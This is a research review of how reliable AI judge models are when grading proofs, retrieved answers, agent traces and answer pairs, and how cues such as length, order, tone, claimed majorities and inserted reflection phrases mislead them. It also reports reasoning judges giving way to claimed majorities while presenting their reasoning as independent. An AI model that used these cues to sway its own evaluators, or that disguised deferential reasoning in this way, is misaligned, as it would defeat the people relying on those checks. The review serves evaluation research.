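Newer judges still miss many flawed university-level proofs. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts and seven judge models graded more than 1,300 proofs written by five models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge, caught 62% of the proofs the experts had failed, while Llama 4 Maverick caught only 25%. The published pass rates imply that GPT-5.2 Pro also failed about 9% of the proofs the experts had passed. Some of the misses may be close calls, because a proof that the experts scored at 0.75 counts as a miss if the judge gave it 0.9.

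Judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, by up to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that judges reward combinatorial proofs that merely look rigorous. But some of the models that wrote the proofs failed most often in combinatorics, so a judge that caught the same share of errors in every subject would still inflate scores more there.

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found a smaller gap between strong and weak judges on olympiad proofs. Averaged over three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 0.77 for Qwen3.5-35B to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models lagged mainly because they accepted flawed proofs more often than the frontier models did, by 13 percentage points on average. Both groups rejected correct proofs at almost the same rate.

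Naik and colleagues identified two ways judges missed errors. Sometimes the judge repeated the flawed reasoning and declared it valid. At other times it supplied a missing justification itself and treated the proof as complete. One of their remedies uses this tendency to fill gaps by instructing the judge to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

With 12 specialised prompts, gpt-oss-120B identified nearly all of 140 known errors at least once, so a lack of mathematical ability doesn't explain most of its misses under ordinary prompts. But no single prompt caught every error, and some led the judge to reject up to 37% of the correct proofs.

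A judge with reasonable average accuracy can still be unsuitable for ranking models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) describes a benchmark whose developers tried gpt-oss-120B and two other affordable judges, but dropped all three because they were either too inaccurate or favoured some models' proofs over others'.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

An operator can correct a judge's bias with a limited number of expert labels. The judge grades a large set of answers, and experts grade a small sample that the judge has also graded. The operator then adjusts the judge's average by its average error on the sample:

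estimated accuracy = judge's average score on the large set + average of (expert score − judge's score) on the sample

This estimate is right on average, but the small sample makes it noisy. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how many expert labels such methods can save, compared with using expert labels alone. For scores that are either right or wrong, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones:

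label-saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means the operator needs half as many expert labels for the same precision. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method that uses only the scores can exceed this limit, however many answers the judge grades.

Their main theorem proves that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers. The factor then cannot exceed 2, so debiasing saves at most half of the expert labels.

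The reason is that a good model makes few errors, while the judge makes at least as many. Suppose that a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times. At best, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers and also 100 correct ones, so only half of its rejections are right. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so the operator needs about 556 expert labels instead of 1,000. If the judge's 100 mistakes are instead all missed errors, it has accepted every answer, and its verdicts save no labels even though 900 of them are still right.

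Without correction, such a judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each gets right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. The judge disagrees with every extra correct answer and marks it wrong, so the best model receives the lowest score.

In experiments on exam questions and MT-Bench, the factor was below 2 in nearly every case, often well below. It clearly exceeded 2 only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no increased the saving, but the factor stayed below 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

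The limit is higher when judging is easier than the task itself. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the factor can reach 4. Checking a proof can be easier than writing one. GPT-5's verdicts matched the experts' on 92% of the Hard2Verify solutions, only 21% of which were correct. If we treat the three models that wrote the solutions as one, GPT-5's verdicts give a ρ² of about 0.59 and a factor of up to 2.4.

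## Errors that cannot be seen in the answer alone

A fluent, consistent answer can be wrong because it contradicts a document the judge has not seen. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example from RAGTruth, a public collection of answers that AI assistants wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators have marked the errors. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in any of three runs. When it also saw the passages, it objected that the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

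The same reply would have been correct if the passages had not mentioned cost, so a judge could not have found the error by reasoning longer about the reply alone.

### What a judge cannot recover by reasoning

Kumar and colleagues explain this limit with the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It says that processing a message cannot add information about where the message came from. For a judge, it takes this form:

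I(error; verdict) ≤ I(error; text shown to the judge)

Here *I* measures how much information one variable carries about another. If the text is identical whether or not the error occurred, the right-hand side is zero, so the verdict carries no information about the error either. The judge then rejects flawed and sound answers at the same rate, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.5 regardless of the model's size.

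*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested judges on such errors in a simulated customer-support desk. In one planted error, an agent refunded the right amount without checking that the customer was eligible, and its reply to the customer was the same as in a correct run. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge that was given only the request and the reply rejected between 34% and 76% of the runs with errors of this kind, depending on the type of error. It rejected the matching correct runs just as often, so these rejections were not evidence that it had detected the errors. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it caught all 200 of these errors and rejected none of the 100 correct runs.

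A judge can still recognise some false statements without a document if it learned the relevant facts in training. Fox and colleagues gave a judge 300 physician-labelled medical texts with no source to check them against, and it caught 51% of the errors at a false alarm rate of 10%. Training knowledge is less useful for recent facts. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a model that could not search correctly answered only 24 of 103 open questions about recent changes. Training knowledge is usually no help with private facts, such as a patient's latest blood test.

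### The same judges with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of missing material on seven public datasets. They ran the same judge with the same prompt twice, once with the material that the answer had to respect and once without it. Their main comparisons used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

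The judges assessed 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which humans labeled whether a document supports each claim. Their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and from 0.775 to 0.795 with it.

On RAGTruth, the judges had to quote any faulty text in 300 answers, 50 of which contained no errors. Annotators had marked the faulty text, and the F1 score here combines the share of it that a judge quoted with the share of the judge's quotations that annotators had marked.

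| Judge | F1 without the source | F1 with the source |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

The most capable judge without the source scored well below the cheapest judge with it. Switching from Gemini to Opus raised the score by 0.024 without the source and by 0.140 with it. So the stronger model was better at using the source, but could do little to make up for not having it.

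Judges without the source also raised many false alarms. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged claims from LLM-AggreFact without the document, it rejected 43% of the supported ones, compared with 15% when it had the document. Its balanced accuracy implies that the share of unsupported claims it caught rose from about 58% to 74%. On a set of news summaries, the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the faulty sentences and 31% of the correct ones.

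The benefit of giving the judge the source depended on where the evidence of an error was. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence lay outside the answer. The source raised detection by an average of 21 percentage points when all the evidence was outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was in the answer. For summaries of long documents, the source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, apparently because the judge could not use material of that length.

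A judge without the material can also make responses worse if a model acts on its criticism. Kumar and colleagues had two open models revise 1,080 responses to instructions whose requirements a program can check. After feedback from a judge that had not seen the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. When the models were told only to revise, it rose to 87%. In a smaller follow-up, the judge saw the user's request but not requirements such as format and length, as if these were in a hidden system prompt. The share still fell by 8 percentage points.

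The study has several weaknesses. Its authors work for a company, Hosho. They wrote down their predictions before the runs, but in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers cannot verify the timing. Of the 81 clauses they tested, 32 met the bar they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. Most of their theory's numerical predictions failed, but all six clauses behind the comparison of the three judges on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth met their bars.

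Some results also depend on how a program matched the judge's complaints to the marked errors. On a larger RAGTruth sample, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found from 65% to 91% under one matching rule but lowered it from 95% to 92% under another. The LLM-AggreFact figures and the F1 scores in the table do not depend on this matching, but the figures for news summaries do. Three judges are also too few to show that no model could do better from its own knowledge, and none is among the strongest models of late 2026.

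### Which parts of the record help

Ghafouri's clinical test, an academic study without outside funding, supports the main finding. Ghafouri gave six open judge models increasing amounts of material about the same agents' work. The table shows the detection rate minus the false alarm rate, averaged over the judges, when they were told to check each step. A value of 0 means the judges could not tell faulty records from correct ones.

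| Material shown | Error left the final answer unchanged | Error changed the final answer | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Agent's actions added | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Patient database's responses added | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Agent's reasoning added | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges that saw only the final answer could not detect even errors that changed that answer. A wrong blood-test value can look as plausible as the right one, so the judge needs to compare it with the database's response. Showing judges the agent's reasoning did not improve detection overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 points, perhaps because the reasoning made the wrong value look supported.

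All six judges scored between −0.04 and 0.04 when given only the final answer and a general instruction to assess it. They scored between 0.67 and 0.81 when given the full record and instructions to check each step, and the larger Qwen3 and gpt-oss models then did better than the smaller ones. A stronger judge helped mainly once it had the evidence, as in Kumar and colleagues' RAGTruth test.

A judge may need only a small part of a long source. When Kumar and colleagues showed a judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, it kept 98% of its detection rate and raised slightly more false alarms. Giving the judge passages from a different question was worse than giving it no document. It found 76% of the marked errors instead of 61%, but its false alarms rose from about 12 to 21 per sound answer.

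### Records with gaps

An incomplete record can make a judge miss errors it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with internet technical standards. Each faulty answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, and in some conditions a line from a record of replacements. The researchers deleted half the replacements from that record, so it listed 24 outdated standards as still in force.

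| Judge | Errors caught from the texts alone | Errors caught with the incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In these misses, the judges gave the record more weight than the evidence in the documents. The data-processing inequality does not explain the misses, because the judges had the same texts in both conditions. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, did not help. A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost detections for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms on standards that a newer document had updated without replacing.

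The reply format may be part of the problem. In a later run, Shah and colleagues let the judges report a conflict between the record and the evidence. Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 errors, while the other judges rarely or never did.

### Judges that look up evidence

The limit applies to a judge with a fixed input, but a judge with tools can fetch some of the missing material. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 516 records of AI agents searching the web, editing files and databases, or using office software. The judge could run its own searches and inspect the files, databases or documents the agent had left behind.

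| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | not tested |

When given tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat all thirteen models that Shi and colleagues tested without tools, and GPT-5-mini beat all but Gemini 3 Pro. Both gained most on PowerPoint tasks and least on database tasks. Allowing more rounds of tool use also helped, but more reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5-mini's F1 score was 76.0% at medium reasoning effort and 73.8% at high, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well with thinking off as on. The F1 scores do not show how much of the gain from tools came from catching more errors and how much from raising fewer false alarms.

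Search adds less when the judge already knows the facts. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of long answers, one of which contained planted factual errors, and asked them to choose the better answer. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time without web search and 81% with it. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it was right 78% of the time without search and 80% with it. The longer prompt alone therefore gave most of the improvement that search did, presumably because GPT-4o knew many of the facts but had not been using them.

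Findeis and colleagues also examined 30 cases in which the judge with tools chose wrongly. It had picked the wrong tool in nine of them, and it made the same mistake with and without tools in 18.

Searching can also bring in misleading material. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of legal fact-checking, a model's combined score for verdicts and supporting cases was worse with unrestricted web search than with no search, partly because the scoring penalised any case outside the test's own list. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), more elaborate search procedures changed what the judge read but did not recover the accuracy the judge had lost on Wikipedia. The loss was on claims whose correct verdict was "not enough information". This verdict may be especially hard to reach because a search that finds nothing does not prove that no evidence exists.

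### Missing material and omissions in the answer

An omission is something the answer should contain but does not. A judge can sometimes notice one using only the question and the answer, for example when a user asks for three causes and the answer gives two. Mittal and Arike created omissions by deleting steps from solutions, and Doddapaneni and colleagues did so by removing facts from answers.

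Judges often miss omissions even when they have all the source material. Fox and colleagues gave their judges the full consultation transcript. When every mention of a fact was removed from a note, their best simple design ranked the damaged note below the complete one in 69% of cases, counting ties as half. When a second mention remained elsewhere in the note, the figure was 53%. Fox and colleagues cite another study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The tasks differ, but this suggests that omissions need not be harder to catch than other errors.

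Listing the transcript's facts and looking for each one in the note helps a judge find omissions. When Fox and colleagues had a model check each fact separately instead of in a single prompt, it caught fewer of the faulty notes (24.6%) but wrongly flagged only 2.7% of the sound ones. Such procedures don't help a judge that has no access to the transcript.

A judge also cannot detect some omissions without the source. If a user asks for every side effect listed in a leaflet, the judge needs the leaflet to know whether the list is complete. Kumar and colleagues looked for this pattern in 166 RAGTruth answers. Without the source, the judge found 53% of the errors when the question required a complete list and 71% when any one correct item would do. Giving the judge the source raised detection by 39 points for the complete-list questions and 25 points for the others, but with so few answers the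 difference between these gains could be due to chance.

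## Surface cues that outweigh errors

A judge can have all the material it needs and still choose a wrong answer because that answer is longer, better formatted or more confident than the right one. It may treat these features as signs of quality and never check the content, or it may identify the error but give it less weight than the style. Judges in other tests have also given too little weight to errors they identified. GPT-4-Turbo mentioned some errors in the FBI benchmark that it did not penalise, and Claude models in Apollo's test often gave low severity scores to violations they had identified.

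A judge that missed an error because it didn't check for it has to check more, but one that detected the error may only need to weigh it differently.

### How to test for a surface cue

Researchers change one feature that has no bearing on correctness and count how many verdicts change. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, illustrate the effect of length with a comparison of 0.9 and 0.11. In this version of their example, someone pads the wrong answer and leaves the right one alone:

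| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair | 0.9 is greater than 0.11. | 0.11 is greater than 0.9. | Right answer |
| Padded pair | 0.9 is greater than 0.11. | Having studied every digit with care, we can conclude that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. | Wrong answer |

The padding describes care but adds no evidence. The judge compared the numbers correctly in the first pair, so ignorance doesn't explain its second verdict. If it had chosen the wrong answer both times, that would have been an ordinary error and not an effect of length. Zhou and colleagues therefore count only the verdicts that were right to begin with:

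bias sensitivity rate = correct verdicts that become wrong after the cue / all originally correct verdicts

This rate can be too high, because a judge may change its verdict when it simply sees the same prompt again. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by sending every original prompt twice:

excess = share of verdicts that change with the cue − share that change on repetition

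Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, changed about 9% of its verdicts on one set of questions when it was given the same prompts again. If a cue changed 12% of them, that would be only 3 points more than repeating the prompts did.

The effect of a cue also depends on which answer has it. A judge that trusts citations makes more mistakes when the worse answer has one, while a judge that distrusts them makes more mistakes when the better answer does. If a test puts citations only on worse answers, the distrustful judge looks unusually accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore put several cues on each answer in turn.

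### Position and length

Answer order affects the strongest judges much less than the weakest. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax-M2 releases. On LLMBar, the smallest Qwen3 model changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped, while the MiniMax models changed 12% to 15%. Across the eight judges, the correlation between accuracy and the share of changed verdicts was −0.957, so more accurate judges were almost always more consistent.

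Part of this link follows from arithmetic, because when a verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge with an average accuracy of *a* over both orders can therefore change its verdict on at most 2(1 − *a*) of the pairs. This limit is 20% at 90% accuracy and 100% at 50% accuracy. The correlation also comes from only one dataset and two model families, and Yang and colleagues do not claim that capability causes the consistency.

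Newer releases were not always better. MiniMax-M2.7, the latest of the four, still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Accuracy differed by at most 2.2 points between successive MiniMax releases, and none of these differences was statistically significant. In the Qwen3 family, the only reliable gain came from increasing the model's size from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%. On the everyday comparisons in PandaLM, the 32-billion-parameter model did no better than the smallest.

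More recent judges are less affected by the order of the answers. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping the answers changed more verdicts than repeating the comparison in the same order. The difference was 37 verdicts per 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Because these figures exclude changes that also occur on repetition, they are not comparable with the 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7.

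The same study tested eight decision models, which give only probabilities, like those in Subramanian's test. All eight were biased by position, with an excess of up to 24 per 100, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the order. An operator can cancel this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the probabilities, which doubles the cost. The models are still cheap even then, since the typical 2026 language-model judge cost 37 times as much.

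Judges' response to length has changed in a different way. Yang and colleagues added the same harmless filler to answers and found that their measure of padding bias fell from 0.547 in the smallest Qwen3 model to about 0.13 in the MiniMax models. Lukassen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, while all five judges from 2026 penalized good answers that GPT-4-Turbo had padded with repetition.

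A judge that penalizes filler can still be swayed by length. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, a rewriting model made the worse answer longer and the better one shorter, which reversed 31% of o4-mini's correct verdicts and 23% of DeepSeek-R1's. Added length may be more persuasive when it looks like detail than when it is plainly filler.

### Twelve cues in one benchmark

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to compare twelve cues under one procedure. For each cue, they sampled 500 pairs of answers that people had ranked. For seven style cues, such as length, citations, formatting, confidence and flattery, Gemini 2.0 Flash removed the feature from the better answer and added it to the worse one. For two more, they changed only the surrounding text, for example by claiming that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. For another, they swapped the order of the answers. For the last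 two, they added a statement of gender or race to the better answer.

The table shows the bias sensitivity rate for four of the cues and for all twelve together. The last column shows the overall drop in accuracy, calculated from the paper's counts of changed verdicts.

| Judge | Length | Formatting | Claimed majority | Order | All twelve | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 41% | 44% | 53% | 35% | 22 points |
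| Prometheus 2 7B | 51% | 53% | 25% | 31% | 42% | 20 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 22% | 22% | 46% | 22% | 10 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23% | 18% | 15% | 8% | 12% | 5 points |
| o4-mini | 31% | 14% | 9% | 9% | 12% | 5 points |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13% | 12% | 23% | 25% | 12% | 2 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11% | 22% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 2 points |

The stronger general models were much less sensitive to the cues than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but each had weak points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was most sensitive to formatting, o4-mini to length and Kimi-K2-Instruct to order. Prometheus 2, although trained as a judge, was more sensitive overall than GPT-3.5 Turbo.

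The best judges look less affected by the cues in the last column than in the rates. With the cues added, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right. Much of its 10% rate may therefore come from ordinary variation between runs or side effects of the rewriting. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, so the cues clearly shifted its verdicts towards the worse answers.

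The benchmark may also leave out some of the most persuasive cues. After the rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each pair again, and Zhou and colleagues dropped the pairs on which it no longer agreed with the human ranking. This left only 291 of the 500 length pairs. The rewriting had probably changed which answer was better in some of the dropped pairs, but in others it may only have misled Gemini. The human rankings also record preferences, so a "correct" verdict here does not always mean that the judge found an error.

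High accuracy on unaltered pairs did not guarantee resistance to the cues. Two reward models, which score answers without writing text, agreed with the human rankings on 83% of the unaltered pairs. The cues reversed 11% of the correct verdicts from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and 23% of those from the other model. So the near-perfect link between accuracy and order flips on LLMBar does not extend to every cue and every kind of judge.

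Zhou and colleagues attribute Skywork's advantage to a larger and cleaner set of training preferences. They also trained judges on pairs in which the losing answer had one of the cues, so that relying on the cue led to a wrong verdict. This training reduced the bias and largely preserved the judges' general accuracy.

### Tone, citations and claimed majorities

The newest judges are no less sensitive to surface cues overall. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, the average excess was 8.7 per 100 for GPT-4o and between 8.6 and 11.3 for the five judges from 2026. Order mattered much less than before, but padding a good answer now counted against it, and the effects of emotional tone and citations had not weakened.

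Tone was the strongest cue for the decision models. When GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful voice, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also biased the language-model judges of 2026.

But these verdicts are not necessarily missed errors. The test material comes from CALM, an earlier collection of bias tests. In the pairs used for tone and padding, both answers are correct and differ only in how clearly they explain the result. In one pair, the better answer works out the price of a pen in plain sentences and the worse one does so in slang. A judge that rejects the plain answer after it is rewritten in an angry voice may be reacting to a real loss of clarity. Only human ratings of the rewritten answers could settle this, and the researchers did not collect any.

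The decision models were less likely to choose an answer if it had a citation. Their typical accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the worse answer had one and fell to 41% when the better answer had one. But all the citations were invented and some were implausible, so it may have been reasonable to distrust them. A test with real citations would show whether these judges penalise those too.

Claimed majorities had less effect on the newest language models. The researchers counted a model as biased if its excess was clearly above 5 per 100. None of the five language models from 2026 met that threshold, but five of the eight decision models did. The excess was 6 per 100 for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 26 for Perplexity Decider and 27 for Clef, two decision models built from it. Turning a language model into a cheaper judge can therefore bring back a bias that the original model had nearly lost.

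In most tests, the cues were more likely to reverse verdicts that the decision models were unsure of. They reversed 30% of the verdicts that a model had given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. An operator could therefore send uncertain verdicts to a second judge, but this would not catch the effects of tone or of a citation attached to the better answer, which reversed even confident verdicts.

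### Faulty steps behind a right result

A correct final result can also act as a cue. In CALM's test, GPT-4-Turbo rewrote the reasoning in the better answer as nonsense but kept the result. This made the other answer better, so a judge that follows the reasoning should change its verdict.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the typical decision model lowered its probability for the broken answer by 0.83 on average, close to a complete reversal. But the faults were obvious. One rewritten answer derived the price of a magazine from a parallel universe and the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale.

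Judges do much worse when the faulty steps look plausible, as in the arguments about computer programs that Recchia and colleagues used in their test. Judges seem to have become less likely to overlook blatant nonsense, but no less likely to overlook faulty steps in believable reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues leave this failure out of JudgeBiasBench because they consider it an error, not a bias. Part of the judge's task is to assess the quality of the steps, so a judge that overlooks a bad step has checked the answer poorly.

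### Perceiving a difference and weighing it

In JudgeProfile, Cao and colleagues separated what judges perceive from how they weigh it. They asked 21 judges for an overall verdict on 50,013 pairs of answers. In separate calls, each judge compared the two answers, shown in both orders, on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and factual accuracy.

Judges that disagreed about the winner often agreed about the attributes. The researchers excluded two small judges with severe position bias and compared the other 19 in pairs. Two judges agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons when they chose different winners, compared with 91.9% when they chose the same one. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, though all rated the same plan as more specific and nearly all rated the other as more insightful.

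To estimate what each judge valued, the researchers predicted its verdicts from its own attribute comparisons:

probability of choosing answer A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Each d records which answer has more of an attribute, each w is the weight of that attribute, b is a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights differed between judges but stayed stable when the researchers estimated them from different halves of the data. In their verdicts, Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness, and Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness. A judge with such weights could detect that an answer is wrong and still choose it.

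Differences in how judges weigh criteria explain only part of their disagreement, and they explain the least when it concerns errors. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more harmful in 91.5% of comparisons, but on which had the more correct final answer in only 66.0% and on which was more factually accurate in 64.2%. Since guessing would give 50%, many of these disputes probably arose because at least one judge had not established which answer was right, and weighing the criteria differently would not fix that.

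Cao and colleagues then tested how much changing only the weights would help. They kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to each dataset's reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

The largest gain by far was on RM-Bench, a test in which style can favor the wrong answer. In the pairs used here, the right answer is plain and the wrong one is more elaborate and heavily formatted.

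| Judge | RM-Bench, before and after | JudgeBench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 83.6% / 99.7% | 93.5% / 80.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.3% / 99.7% | 88.3% / 79.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50.0% / 95.8% | 59.7% / 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 46.9% / 97.9% | 66.9% / 63.0% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.7% / 94.1% | 61.7% / 63.6% |
| Average of 21 judges | 65.1% / 94.4% | 73.2% / 70.9% |

The scores before reweighting show how strongly style can outweigh an error. Mistral Small 24B chose the right answer in fewer than a third of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Kimi-K3, the stronger judge, chose the right answer in 84%, so formatting misled it much less often, though still sometimes.

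The scores after reweighting are weaker evidence of error detection than they appear. The plain answer was always right in these pairs, and the longer answer was right in only 3.8% of them, so a rule that always picked the shorter answer would have scored about 96% without checking for errors. The reweighting could have produced nearly the same rule from attributes such as length and formatting.

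The results on JudgeBench support this reading, because style gives little help there. Reweighting lowered average accuracy by more than two points, and Kimi-K3's by 13. Kimi-K3's original verdicts evidently relied on something that a weighted sum of attributes could not reproduce, probably its work in solving the problem. Reweighting suits an operator who wants a judge to follow a particular standard, but it does not replace checking answers for errors.

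### Whether reasoning protects against cues

A judge model that reasons can check the content before a surface cue decides its verdict, but the cue can also influence the reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models included DeepSeek-R1, the counterpart of DeepSeek-V3, and a Llama 3.3 model that had learned to reason from R1.

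The researchers added either a false claim that most people favoured the wrong answer or a false statement from an authority supporting that answer. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over four datasets.

| Judge | Claimed majority, everyday preferences | False authority, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.5 | 13.8 |
| The same, trained to reason | 27.8 | 19.8 |
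| DeepSeek-V3 | 32.5 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.5 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 7.3 | 6.5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models remain vulnerable to these cues, and the losses are large. But both reasoning models lost less to a claimed majority than their non-reasoning counterparts. With false authority, the reasoning model lost less in the DeepSeek pair but more in the Llama pair. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning mode, lost least in both columns, so something other than reasoning must also protect a judge. Each factual question had ten options, so that part of the test is closer to answering questions than to grading answers.

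The researchers also read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and the Llama version wrote before their verdicts. It typically began with an independent assessment, then considered the claim about the majority and adjusted the criteria to fit the majority's choice. A reader who saw only the finished argument could mistake it for an independent one.

Text that imitates reflection can sway a judge model. When Wang and colleagues placed a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the two answers, DeepSeek models became more likely to choose the second. The researchers suggest that these models treat the first answer as a draft and the second as the conclusion, because their training examples end with the answer.

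Models without reasoning training also have this weakness. DeepSeek-V3 behaved the same way, and on one dataset it leaned towards the later answer more strongly than DeepSeek-R1 even without the phrase. A similar phrase, one of Zhou and colleagues' twelve cues, reversed 11% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts but 34% of those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning mode.

Warning the models about these cues helped in some cases. On one preference dataset, the claim of majority support had lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 63% to 50%. An instruction to ignore popular opinion, authority, position and distractions raised it to 68%, and five worked examples raised it to 75%. On chemistry questions with the same cue, the same instruction lowered the accuracy of three of the five models, while a general instruction to check for bias raised the accuracy of all five.

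A judge may also accept statements too readily without any added cue. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Barkett, Long and Thakur, 2025) measured this "truth-bias", the tendency to believe a statement whether or not it is true, in 4,800 judgments by eight models. Reasoning models showed less truth-bias than other models but more than people. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an average truth-bias rate of 59.3% for reasoning models and rates of 67% to 99% for early language models.

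*Reasoning Isn't Enough* reports that o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 recognised true statements well but deceptive ones poorly. This imbalance matters for error detection but is not visible in the average. In other tests, some judges have accepted answers with no content.

### Fluent reasoning in the answer

Many models now show their reasoning along with their answer. The reasoning gives a judge more to check, but also more fluent text that may persuade it. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges accept or reject the same answers with and without the writer's reasoning. The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning of their own.

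In one test, the small model Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions and got 23% right. The paper reports missed errors and false alarms as shares of all the answers, and the rates below are calculated from those figures.

| Judge | Answer only: detection / false alarms | With reasoning: detection / false alarms | Balanced accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% / 16% | 14% / 4% | 0.67 / 0.55 |
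| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% / 6% | 26% / 6% | 0.68 / 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 70% / 11% | 71% / 17% | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% / 9% | 77% / 25% | 0.73 / 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% / 9% | 92% / 44% | 0.81 / 0.74 |

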